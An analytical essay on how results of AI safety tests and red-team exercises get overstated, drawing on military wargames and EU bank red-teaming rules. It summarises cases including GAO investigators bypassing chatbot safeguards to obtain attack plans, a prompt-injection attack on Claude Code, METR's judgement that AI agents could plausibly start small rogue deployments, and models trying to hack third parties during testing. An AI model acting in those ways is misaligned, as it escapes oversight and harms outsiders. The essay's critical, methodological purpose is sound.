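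The five-hour figure has a separate problem, which is that it is the fastest of 12 runs. Like Constantin, Shanklin (2026) used it in a headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks UK's Hardest Cybersecurity Test In Five Hours*, for the technology site Engadget. The fastest time also depends on how many runs the testers make, since an extra run can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If AISI had stopped after six runs, the figure in the headline might have been about eight or twelve hours.

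Constantin's article later gives the medians, which are 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These are much better to compare because both models attacked the same network under the same conditions. A corrected sentence could be "GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to get through the network, roughly a third of the time its predecessor needed."

The building time is still worth reporting because it shows how much work testing takes. AISI expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, but two models got through it the first time anyone used it. If a test takes five months to build and new models beat it on first use, testers will struggle to keep up. A writer can explain this without implying a race between the models and the people who built the network.

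### What "failed" means

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the American auditors released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. That spring, GAO's investigators had tried to get each chatbot to help plan an attack. GAO used two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It chose the four platforms because they were the most used in April, and assigned two to each scenario at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026). (The blog's writers state that they read GAO's summary and not the full 61 pages, a disclosure that more news coverage could copy.)

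Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them each time, and each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were viable.

GAO tested each platform once, and the sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of reports from 11 outlets. The published report does not match plans to platforms, so readers cannot use it to rank the four companies. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

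For any one platform, one success in one test is compatible with true success rates from 5 to 100 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit. If the four platforms are treated as interchangeable, four successes in four tests raise the lower limit to about 47 per cent. But pooling the results is questionable, because the platforms come from different companies and faced two different scenarios.

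The test doesn't seem to have heavily favoured the attackers. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users, and GAO describes their techniques as common. They did have the advantage of not having to fear arrest. Still, their four successes are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than four successes by specialists with inside information would have been.

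Much of the coverage used the word "failed", which can mean that a safeguard never reacted, that it reacted but didn't stop the attacker on that occasion, or that it doesn't work in general. GAO found that the safeguards reacted but did not stop its investigators.

Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, for the government technology site Nextgov, used the word "fail" accurately. According to the article's description, the guardrails on the four chatbots failed "to prevent federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks", which specifies both what the guardrails failed to do and who was trying to get past them. Raw Story's headline, *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), omits both. The present tense of "guardrails fail" makes it sound like a description of what they normally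 do. The headline also mentions only bombings, which were the subject of two of the four tests.

GAO described its results in two ways. According to The Stochastic Parrot, GAO's Kevin Walsh said that the safeguards "didn't work" and "failed", but he was speaking of "our single test of each of these companies". The written report describes safeguards that triggered and that investigators then circumvented. Walsh's wording is defensible, since the safeguards did not prevent what they were meant to prevent. It becomes misleading when a reporter repeats it without mentioning that GAO ran only one test of each company.

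A headline can mislead even without the word "failed". NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026) doesn't mention a test, safeguards or anyone asking for the plans, so a listener might imagine chatbots producing them spontaneously. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, at least made clear that they were reporting an ability, and their article's description mentions the bypassed safeguards. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) was the fullest of these headlines. Its last four words told readers that this was a test and that the companies had some protection in place.

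With more room, a reporter could write, "GAO investigators tested four chatbots once each. Safeguards reacted on all four, but the investigators still got an attack plan from each within 12 hours."

### From "could" to "would" and "will"

GAO's web page has two versions of its main finding. In the "Fast Facts" at the top, the investigators' prompts produced "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". In the fuller findings below, the prompts produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor" with planning and carrying out attacks.

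The chatbots produced information, which could cause harm only if someone wanted to use it, obtained what the plan required and carried it out without being stopped. GAO's checks with experts are evidence that the plans could have worked, which covers one of those steps. They don't show how often people would attempt such attacks, and a success rate can't be used to estimate risk without that kind of information. An accurate summary would therefore say, "Four chatbots gave GAO investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack."

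GAO also reported that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. This is a fairer comparison than the one between five hours and five months, because both times are for the same job. It would be more reliable if someone timed a group assembling a similar plan without AI.

The main conclusion of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is particularly easy to distort. METR wrote that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". The same sentence adds that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, meaning able to withstand security and monitoring measures.

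Nearly every word of METR's claim limits it. "Plausibly" means that METR could not rule it out, not that METR saw it happen. "Start" and "small" describe the beginning of something limited. The past tense refers to a one-month assessment window, from mid-February to mid-March. Removing these limits one at a time might look harmless, but the result would be "AI agents can go rogue".

Someone who wants an alarming story can also quote only the first half of the sentence, and a company that wants a reassuring one can quote only the second. Either quotation would be accurate but misleading. METR's forecast can be misreported in a similar way. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, meaning that if agents started one, it might be harder to stop. Writing that rogue deployments "will increase" would turn this into a prediction about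 their number.

A fair short summary would be "METR judged that in early 2026, AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust."

Even a careful-sounding summary can drop a qualification. A commenter on the Substack version of METR's executive summary wrote that METR admitted companies could leave the process silently "at any time". METR wrote that they could leave at any point before approving non-public information for the report. The commenter also said that METR held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR did acknowledge that those relationships affected some of its judgement calls, but it said it left out particular claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its core assessment.

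Both changes make METR's admission sound worse than it was, and they happen to help the comment's broader argument that a voluntary evaluator needs the companies more than they need the evaluator. That argument may well be right, but readers should be especially careful with a paraphrase when its author is using it to argue for something.

### Zero per cent, then eighty

A test that the defence passes is just as easy to overstate. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary for a British technology consultancy, discusses a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool has a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test whether this mode could resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios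 ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in this kind of problem, then tried his own attack. It succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample.

Bad luck in the first test can't explain the difference. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. If the ten repeats of each scenario were so similar that they should count as one attempt, the limit would be about 4 per cent, still far below 60 per cent. More likely, the 72 scenarios did not include anything close enough to Rehberger's attack.

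Reporting the rate as 0.00 per cent also suggests more precision than the test could provide. Showing that the true rate is below 0.005 per cent, and so rounds to 0.00, would take about 60,000 independent attempts without a success. "None of 720 attempts in 72 prepared scenarios succeeded" would be more accurate, and it would prompt readers to ask who prepared the scenarios and whether the attackers could adapt.

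Heaton thinks such numbers mislead because they support a much narrower claim than people assume, not because they are dishonest. That seems right, and it applies to Rehberger's number too. Heaton's subheading, "Zero, then eighty", gives the top of the range but omits the small sample. The figure is for one expert's attack, and most people's use of the tool presumably involves no attack, but a customer who saw only the subheading might think that using the tool carried an 80 per cent chance of something going wrong. A corrected version would be "One researcher's targeted attack worked in most of a small number of attempts."

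A reassuring result can also go out of date. A company that quoted the reassuring half of METR's conclusion in December as evidence that its current agents were under control would be applying it to a period it did not cover. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 for much the same reason.

### Dismissing a bad result as unrealistic

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, GAO's 2018 review of American weapon systems, some officials called test results unrealistic, partly because of the information and access that test teams received. National Security Agency officials replied that testers get this help to compensate for their limits on time and money, since real adversaries do not face the same limits, and to better represent a capable attacker.

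Other findings in the review had little to do with the testers' access, so they would stand even if every complaint about the help the testers received were valid. One system's intrusion alarm detected the test team, but its warnings were so constant that the operators had stopped paying attention to them. In another case, only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment had been fixed by the time of the next.

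A critic is justified in dismissing a result as unrealistic if they can name an advantage the real attacker would lack and give good reason to think the result depended on it. The best evidence is another run without that advantage. Without a rerun, the critic can show that the winning attack used the advantage directly, as when testers log in with a password they were given. If the testers never used the password, the fact that they had it is no reason to dismiss the result.

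The objection also has to address the specific claim being made. For example, the extra starting access in Zero Energy is a good objection to a newspaper report that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a company from the internet, but a weak one to a report about what the model can do once it has a foothold inside.

AI companies have made a similar argument about incidents during testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying an incident occurred with "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". This is a fair response to anyone who thinks ordinary customers' chatbots are doing the same thing, but a much weaker response to the concern that models may act against outsiders during a test. Axios reports that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during British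 safety testing. Those third parties were outside the test, so its artificial conditions did little to protect them.

Writers who call a test "unrealistic" could usually state a more useful, specific objection, such as "The testers had inside information that an outside attacker would lack, and they have not yet tried the attack without it." Readers then know what the objection is, and the testers know what to do next.

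### Where the exaggeration starts

Research on health news suggests that much of the exaggeration is already there when a story reaches reporters. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the research paper it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

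| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. The last column shows that reporters added some exaggeration of their own. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so the universities may have gained little from them.

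The study was observational, so it can't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers, reporters and the scientists they interview may all be tempted to overstate the same research.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested the causal claim in a randomised trial with nine British press offices. The researchers assigned 312 press releases to four groups. In one, they adjusted the headline and main claims to match the strength of the evidence. In another, they added an explicit statement about whether the research could show cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and the fourth got neither. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

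News headlines matched the evidence 56 per cent of the time when the researchers had assigned the press release to have its claims adjusted, and 52 per cent otherwise. The difference was small, but press offices did not always keep the suggested changes, and some releases in the other groups were already cautious. When the researchers instead compared releases by their actual content, the figures were 60 per cent for cautious releases and 32 per cent for the rest. This comparison was not randomised, so the cautious releases may also have differed in other ways.

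Adding caveats to press releases worked less well. Only about 20 per cent of news stories included a caveat when the release had one, compared with almost none when it didn't. Adjusting the claims did not reduce coverage, as 55 per cent of releases got into the news either way.

These results apply only partly to AI testing, and the 81 per cent and 20 per cent figures can't be applied to coverage of AI tests. Both studies were about British health research, and the errors they counted, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause, are different from leaving out a red team's advantages. University press officers usually describe a paper that someone else wrote, while AI testers and companies often announce their own results. Neither study examined social media posts by the people involved, which also spread AI news.

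The mechanism probably carries over, since reporters in both fields work quickly from a short text supplied by someone else. The coverage of Zero Energy fits this. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, posted on X that the models "blew through" the institute's toughest tests and that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Constantin used the first phrase in a headline, and Shanklin used the second in the article's description. The post, as Constantin reproduces it, does not mention that the safeguards were off. GAO's "would cause harm" likewise came from GAO's own summary.

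These are only a few examples, and the EconoTimes article points the other way, because AISI's announcement had the caveat near the top and the article still moved it down. This roughly fits the trial, in which most news stories left out a caveat even when the press release contained it. A tester who wants the public to know about a condition should probably put it in the same sentence as the result, where a reporter is less likely to leave it out.

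## Reporting rules from wargaming

Military planners were running wargames and arguing about what the results meant long before anyone tested AI safeguards. Some of their reporting rules come from a 2002 American exercise in which the red team sank the blue team's fleet and the organisers returned most of it to play.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) is a guide to how professional wargames fail. It defines a *wargame* as a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual forces and in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. The players decide only what to attempt, and someone else *adjudicates*, or decides what happens as a result. If the red team fires ten missiles at a ship, the adjudicator may roll dice, run a computer model or rely on experience to decide whether the ship sinks. Adjudicators usually belong to the *control cell*, the group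 that runs the game.

Playing a wargame once shows only one of many possible outcomes. A different dice roll or a bolder player might have changed the ending, and one play doesn't show how easily. In The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes*, the test pilot Mark Jones asks whether a game played a hundred times would always end the same way. He wants reports to give the range of possible outcomes and some estimate of how often each would occur, as well as who won. As a caution, he cites wargames played before the 1991 Gulf War, which pointed to more than 20 times as many coalition casualties as there were.

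Playing more often might not have helped, because if every play had overrated the Iraqi army in the same way, a hundred plays would have agreed with each other and still been wrong. Seitz and Ji argue in *Wargaming Taiwan* against using wargames even to estimate the probability of victory, and value them mainly for what they reveal about how people make decisions. A frequency can still be useful if the reader takes it as how often something happened in the game, not how often it would happen in a war.

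### Millennium Challenge 2002

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which worked on getting the armed services to fight together, held Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by one of the command's analysts, puts the cost at $250 million and the number of personnel at about 13,500. The event combined computer simulations with live troops, ships and aircraft, so it was partly a wargame and partly a field exercise. It was mainly meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for ending wars quickly through better information and a mix of military, diplomatic and economic pressure. In a scenario set in 2007, the blue team faced a rogue commander in the Gulf.

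Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led the red team. He attacked first, after receiving what looked like an ultimatum. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains declassified documents, his forces used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat a simulated navy battle group in ten minutes.

Van Riper described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), a memo dated three days before the event ended. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged how many ships the attack had put out of action. The organisers then found that a fault in the linked computer models had stopped blue missiles from shooting down air-launched ones. When the officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, his count fell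 by only one ship, a cruiser. The control cell nevertheless ruled that the blue team had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the cell had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for the blue team to continue.

*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) gives a slightly different account, in which the control cell brought the fleet back several times and removed some of the red team's capabilities each time, until the blue team could compete. Van Riper described a reduced count of losses rather than a series of restarts, so the exact sequence is uncertain. All three men had worked on the red side, which may have influenced their criticism.

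Van Riper listed the limits on his team one by one. He usually gave the control cell's reason and his own view of how much each limit would affect the assessment of the concept. These are some of the main ones:

| When | Change | Control cell's reason | Effect on the assessment, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The red team could not launch significant attacks at night except in response to the blue team | Too few staff to run the event around the clock | Significant |
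| 28 and 29 July | The control cell rewrote the night rules twice, and the final version let only the blue team start a land battle | None given | Minimal, but nobody should use the night results |
| 29 July | The exercise director began directing red forces, bypassing Van Riper | The blue team was not ready for landings that had to match live events | Very significant |
| 29 July and 1 August | The red team could not use chemical weapons | Out of character for the red commander; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
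| 5 August | Red forces had to surrender two of four disputed islands | The blue team could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate by itself |

Some orders were very detailed. On 29 July the control cell had red air-defence units turn on their radars and absorb the expected blue strikes, and planned to switch the units off in the simulation if that didn't work. When the blue team could not find the red commander, the control cell scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

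By then a blue victory in Millennium Challenge was no longer evidence for the concept, because the blue team was going to win whether the concept was good or bad. Van Riper concluded that the command could credibly present the event only as a training exercise. Likewise, we learn nothing from a test stacked in the red team's favour if that team would beat any safeguard.

He also called the event "rigged", but his list of faults is more useful because it lets a reader discount particular findings. He considered some minor, such as simulated news coverage that favoured the blue team. He was much harsher about the blue team's ballistic missile defence, which had fired 67 more interceptors than would have been available, and wrote that nobody should draw any conclusions from its success.

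### The command's defence

General Kernan, who headed the command, answered the criticism at a press conference a month after the event (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He agreed that the red team had sunk the fleet but said the fleet's position had been unrealistic. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the simulation copied their positions, whereas a real fleet would have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the software kept attacking commercial traffic. Both gave the red team an accidental advantage, and both are good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have sunk in ten minutes.

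Kernan attributed other changes to a shortage of time. The organisers had about 17 days in all, and they had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours because the services needed them for real operations. If chemical weapons had contaminated a real landing area, the commander would have waited or landed somewhere else, but the live troops could do neither. Kernan thought Van Riper had judged the experiment as if it were an exercise, and had not known about many of these constraints. A message of 29 July supports part of this defence. In it, the control cell attributed the changes to a "real world event" that was driving the simulations.

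This is a good argument for continuing after the fleet sank, since stopping would have wasted the time of thousands of people, but it doesn't explain every change. The surrender of the two islands made up for the blue team's lack of strength. The ban on chemical weapons was explained first by the red commander's character, then by secrecy rules, and then by the landing schedule. All three explanations may be true, but a reason recorded at the time is more convincing than one given to reporters afterwards.

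The early defeat was also informative, despite the red team's accidental advantages. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told reporters that a new intelligence method called operational net assessment should have helped the blue staff to anticipate the attack. The organisers could see the attack coming, but the blue staff did not expect it. The fleet's position near the shore may explain why so many ships sank, but not why the staff were surprised.

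The command could have reported the first battle as one result, along with the red team's accidental advantages, and everything afterwards as a second result with a restricted red team. Readers could then have used either result without first deciding whether someone had fixed the outcome in advance, which Kernan denied.

### Who analysed the results

According to Anderson and Dilegge, the control cell promised the red team that the analysis would mention the earlier results, but the analysis did not mention them. They also say the command never released an independent analysis. Myers told readers of a military journal that the event had made "significant progress in validating several new concepts". He described the opposing force as aggressive but did not mention the sunken fleet or the restart.

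The Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the Secretary of Defense, provided an outside review, but it worked from short presentations and did not examine the event's design or execution. It complained that the command had not distinguished what happened from interpretations and opinions. It recommended a simple account of the fight, what each side had tried to do, what the command thought it had learned, and what the command planned to do next.

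The board still found several results persuasive. One was how quickly a small group of specialists had turned a single service's headquarters into an effective joint one. That finding hardly depends on whether the red team was free to win. The board was less persuaded by the claims for operational net assessment and for "effects-based operations", a method of planning around how the enemy will react. Both are difficult to test without an enemy who can react freely. Kernan had also told reporters that these two ideas needed more work, so the command was more cautious about them than the word "validating" suggests.

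Van Riper's memo was secret, and the Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it. Until then, the public could read the accusations and the denials but not the full list of changes.

### What the organisers should have done differently

Cash told reporters that his directorate had both developed the concepts and designed the experiment. Anderson and Dilegge would not let people run or analyse a game that tests their own concept. They compare doing so to letting students grade their own tests.

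A working group of experienced wargamers suggested limiting the sponsor's role in the game (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). The sponsor helps to set the objectives and approves the written rules for adjudication. Once play starts, the sponsor may join the red team but may not play for the blue team or adjudicate. Independent reviewers check everything from the assumptions to the analysis. This seems more practical than excluding the sponsor entirely, since the people responsible for a concept often understand it best.

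Another of Anderson and Dilegge's rules is never to claim that a single wargame has validated anything, although they accept that a series of games may discredit a truly bad concept. One game can still be evidence for or against a concept, but "validated" implies that the question is settled. The working group adds that the blue team must be able to lose. If the organisers would have rescued it anyway, its win is no evidence that the concept works.

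The organisers should also keep a log of every change to the rules, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever ordered it. Van Riper's memo is close to such a log, but readers may suspect a losing commander of making excuses, so it is better for the control cell to keep one. Whenever an adjudicator overrules a model or an expert, the report should give both answers. The Millennium Challenge report, for example, would have printed the naval officer's count of lost ships next to the official count of four.

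### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Playing a game repeatedly under different assumptions makes it easier to see what the result depends on. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, ran 24 times. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, three runs used the *base case*, the designers' main set of assumptions, and the other 21 varied those assumptions. Written rules determined outcomes such as how many anti-ship missiles a fleet could intercept, so the results depended less on the referees' judgement.

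The base case of a think tank's Taiwan war game assumed, among other things, that China's amphibious forces would be as competent as American ones were late in the Second World War. Seitz and Ji list the assumptions of a run from the summer of 2022: the United States could use bases in Japan and fight alongside Japanese forces, China committed all its available amphibious, naval, air and rocket forces, and neither side could use nuclear weapons. In the most drastic variant, Taiwan fought alone. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* reported that August, when 22 runs were planned, that the United States was heavily involved in all the others.

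According to CSIS, the invasion failed in most scenarios and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but American and allied losses included tens of thousands of military personnel, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reported that the outcomes ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory.

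The designers chose the variants, so "most scenarios" is not a probability that China would lose a war. If they had chosen more variants that favoured China, China would probably have won more often, although nothing about the real Taiwan would have changed. They repeated only the base case under the same assumptions, and ran it only three times. Even if all three runs had ended the same way, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on how often that outcome would occur would be only 37 per cent.

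Some coverage presented the game as a forecast. Task & Purpose called the result a "prediction", and the South China Morning Post called it the think tank's "latest estimate". The headline of EurAsian Times' *10,000 PLA Troops Killed, 150 Fighter Jets Shot Down* continued with "US Predicts", which also attributed the think tank's game to the United States. In University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan*, a commentator described the result as what "would most likely happen". Responsible Statecraft gave the number of runs and the range of outcomes in just one sentence.

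Seitz and Ji had warned about this while the games were still going on. They thought that press figures, such as the loss of twenty American warships, made the results look more precise than they were. A better summary would be "In 24 runs, China usually failed to take Taiwan, but the outcome ranged from a quick defeat to a Chinese victory, depending on the assumptions."

Comparing games by different organisations is much less informative than comparing variants of the same game. In May 2022, the Center for a New American Security ran a televised game set in 2027. It gave China more advanced weapons than the CSIS game did and allowed both sides to use nuclear weapons. China attacked American forces in the first round and later carried out a nuclear test off the American west coast. The different rules or the particular players may have encouraged this escalation, and one play isn't enough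 to separate their effects.

### Which rules carry over to AI tests

A wargame takes the time of many experts, so few organisations can play one as often as CSIS, which ran a later game about a blockade of Taiwan 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*. Automated AI tests are much easier to repeat. AISI ran each of the two Astra models 12 times against Zero Energy, which in wargaming terms is one base case played 12 times with no variants. In its earlier game, CSIS ran the base case three times and also ran 21 variants. AISI's 12 runs per model are better evidence of how much luck affected the result, but little evidence of how it would change if, for example, security staff were watching the network.

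AI testers can often repeat a test and also vary its conditions, for example with 12 runs of the base case and another 12 with one condition changed. This is harder with a human red team. The testers can reset the network, but the team will remember what worked, so later runs are not independent of earlier ones.

Adjudication matters in both wargames and AI tests, though AI testers can observe more of what happens directly. When a model opens a protected file in a test, nobody has to roll dice to decide whether it succeeded. Someone may still have to judge whether a code change was sabotage, or whether a guard would have responded to an alarm in time. The report should include these judgements and name whoever made them. Both fields also use invented scenarios, and repeating the exercise, however often, won't show whether the scenario resembles the real danger.

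Recording changes and restarts is probably even more important for AI tests than for wargames. Thousands of people took part in Millennium Challenge, so the sinking of the fleet was hard to keep secret. An AI tester could discard ten automated runs without anyone else noticing. There are often good reasons to restart, such as a software fault, but readers need to know how many runs the testers discarded and whether they had seen the results first.

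The rule of separating owners from analysts also applies to AI tests, although it is difficult to follow. A company that builds a safeguard may also design the test, choose the red team and write the report. Outside reviewers may have to rely on what the company gives them, as METR's reviewers did when they assessed Anthropic's risk report. The Defense Science Board similarly had to rely on short presentations. The company could follow the working group's advice and put the safeguard's builders on the red team, where their knowledge would be useful. But the builders might prefer to lose, so the test would need a positive control to check that they were trying.

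The rule against "validated" needs a small adjustment for AI tests. The fleet in a wargame is imaginary, but an AI test can use the same monitor that the company will use. The testers can therefore say that this version of the monitor stopped these particular attacks, but not that the test validated the monitor for general use.

Anderson and Dilegge advise making a major wargame part of a programme that lasts at least a year. This advice fits AI less well, because the model may be out of date before the programme ends. The Defense Science Board's preference for smaller, more frequent experiments suits AI better.

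They also advise against combining a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, because the combination has too many variables to analyse. The board was less strict, and thought that training and experimentation had reinforced each other in Millennium Challenge. AI companies face a similar choice when they test safeguards on systems their staff are using for real work. The test is more realistic, but the company may have to stop an attack early to protect that work. It should then report the attempt as interrupted, not as a win for the blue team.

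## Reporting rules from penetration testing

The fullest list of the changes to Millennium Challenge came from the red team's commander, and the public could not read it until 2024. Reporting rules are stricter for teams that test the security of large European banks by attacking them. Since July 2025, EU law has required these teams to report any help they received, any goals they missed and any departures from their plan.

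### Two kinds of security test

A *penetration test* is a search for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. A bank might give testers a week to find faults in its new website. In a *threat-led red-team test*, the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker and attack the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. The bank's defenders don't know the test is happening. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the EU's rules for these tests, staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual and so change its outcome.

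A website that withstands a penetration test may be well built, but the result is no evidence that anyone would notice an intruder who got in some other way. A threat-led test can provide that evidence, but it may find fewer technical faults because the testers need only one working route.

Either kind of test can begin with an *assumed breach*, in which the testers start inside the network, as the models in Zero Energy did by accident. The organisation might give them an ordinary employee's account, which saves time if it believes someone will get in eventually.

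### The documents in a TIBER-EU test

The European Central Bank publishes TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), a framework for threat-led tests of financial firms. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks. A small group of the firm's staff, called the *control team* (a name unrelated to control evaluations), manages the test and keeps it secret from colleagues. A public authority follows the test throughout. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says that a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" and should show the firm its strengths and weaknesses.

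National authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but they must apply the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led tests. The Commission modelled its detailed rules for those tests on TIBER-EU, and the annexes to its regulation list what each document must contain. The ECB's guidance repeats those lists and adds advice that is not binding under DORA.

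The testers first write a plan that sets out their goals, the routes they expect to take and the leg-ups they may need. The European Commission allows leg-ups only when the testers can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The plan must include deadlines for providing them. Testers who follow the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also state who will grant each leg-up and how to ask for it. Agreeing all this early saves time and makes the record more believable, because it is harder for the testers to exaggerate their need for help later, or for the firm to refuse help in order to look secure. The testers can still ask for other leg-ups during the attack, but the control team and the authority's test manager must both approve them.

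Within four weeks of the attack ending, the testers must report which goals they reached and missed, which routes and methods worked and which failed, how they departed from the plan, and what leg-ups they received. The failures matter because a reader who sees only the successful route can't tell how many others the testers tried first. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also recommends a short plain-language account for the board that includes the leg-ups.

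The defenders then write their own report. For each step of the attack, they list what they detected and the supporting log entries, and they explain why the successful attacks worked. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), they may reject a finding by the testers with justification, and the two teams discuss the disagreement when they replay the attack together.

Finally, the tested firm writes a summary for its senior managers and the authority. The summary leaves out technical detail but must repeat the leg-ups, the missed goals and the departures from the plan. This may be the most useful rule for AI testers to copy, because conditions tend to disappear when someone shortens a report, as happened in the coverage of Zero Energy.

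The summary must also mention any restart in which the red and blue teams worked together openly, which they may do only if the test can't otherwise continue. One permitted method is "catch-and-release", in which the defenders catch the testers and then let them carry on. This is a little like returning a sunken fleet to play, but the authority must approve it first and the firm must report the conditions.

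| Document | Binding under DORA | Added by ECB guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Goals, expected routes, possible leg-ups and their deadlines | Who grants each leg-up, and by what process |
| Red-team report | Goals reached and missed, routes that worked and failed, departures from the plan, leg-ups granted | How skilled an attacker would really have needed to be, and how much damage was possible without the limits of a test |
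| Blue-team report | What the defenders detected, their view of the testers' findings, their own analysis of causes | Why the existing controls missed the rest |
| Summary | Leg-ups used, goals reached and missed, departures from the plan, detections | Strong controls that the testers could not get past |

Unfortunately, the entry on skill is only advice. The ECB gives the example of testers who imitate a hostile state but succeed with a method that a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools could have used. Without that entry, a board might not know that the testers hadn't needed a state's resources, and could dismiss the result because few attackers have them, much as the head of TSA dismissed his "super-terrorists".

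### What a leg-up record shows

The ECB lists three reasons why testers may get stuck and need a leg-up: they have run out of time, they don't understand the firm's business well enough, or the firm has protected itself successfully. Only in the third case did the defence clearly hold, so readers need to know why testers were given a leg-up as well as what help they received.

The security firm mnemonic, which carries out TIBER tests, has published the form it uses for leg-ups, meaning help given to the red team. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* explains that each entry states the help, the reason for it, the real attacker's advantage it makes up for, and what the red team must try first. One such advantage is time, since the firm estimates that a serious attacker may have between six months and two years, while a red team has four to six weeks for each scenario. The firm prefers giving information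 to giving practical assistance, and prefers either to giving access. It rules out switching off the organisation's security controls or handing over the goal itself.

Two of the firm's real entries show how much leg-ups can differ. In one, the red team searched for a week and was then given details of the systems it was looking for. It later concluded that it could have assembled most of those details itself, so the rest of the result hardly depends on this help. In the other, the team had tried for two weeks to break in from outside and failed, and a first leg-up of information had not helped. The control team then gave it a foothold on a server, which mnemonic describes as about the most help it is willing to give. From then on, the scenario was an assumed-breach test.

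Here is an entry for an invented bank, whose testers were trying to reach its payment system. The last two rows are not in mnemonic's form, although the firm's reports describe how it used each leg-up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Help given | An ordinary employee's laptop and account |
| When | Day 22 |
| Why | The time planned for getting in had run out |
| What the red team had failed to do first | Get in from outside during three weeks of attempts |
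| What the help makes up for | The months that a real attacker could spend waiting for one employee to make a mistake |
| Later findings that depend on it | The testers reached the payment system on day 40, and nobody answered the alarm they set off there |
| Findings that do not depend on it | Staff reported the testers' deceptive emails, and the bank's website revealed too much about its software |

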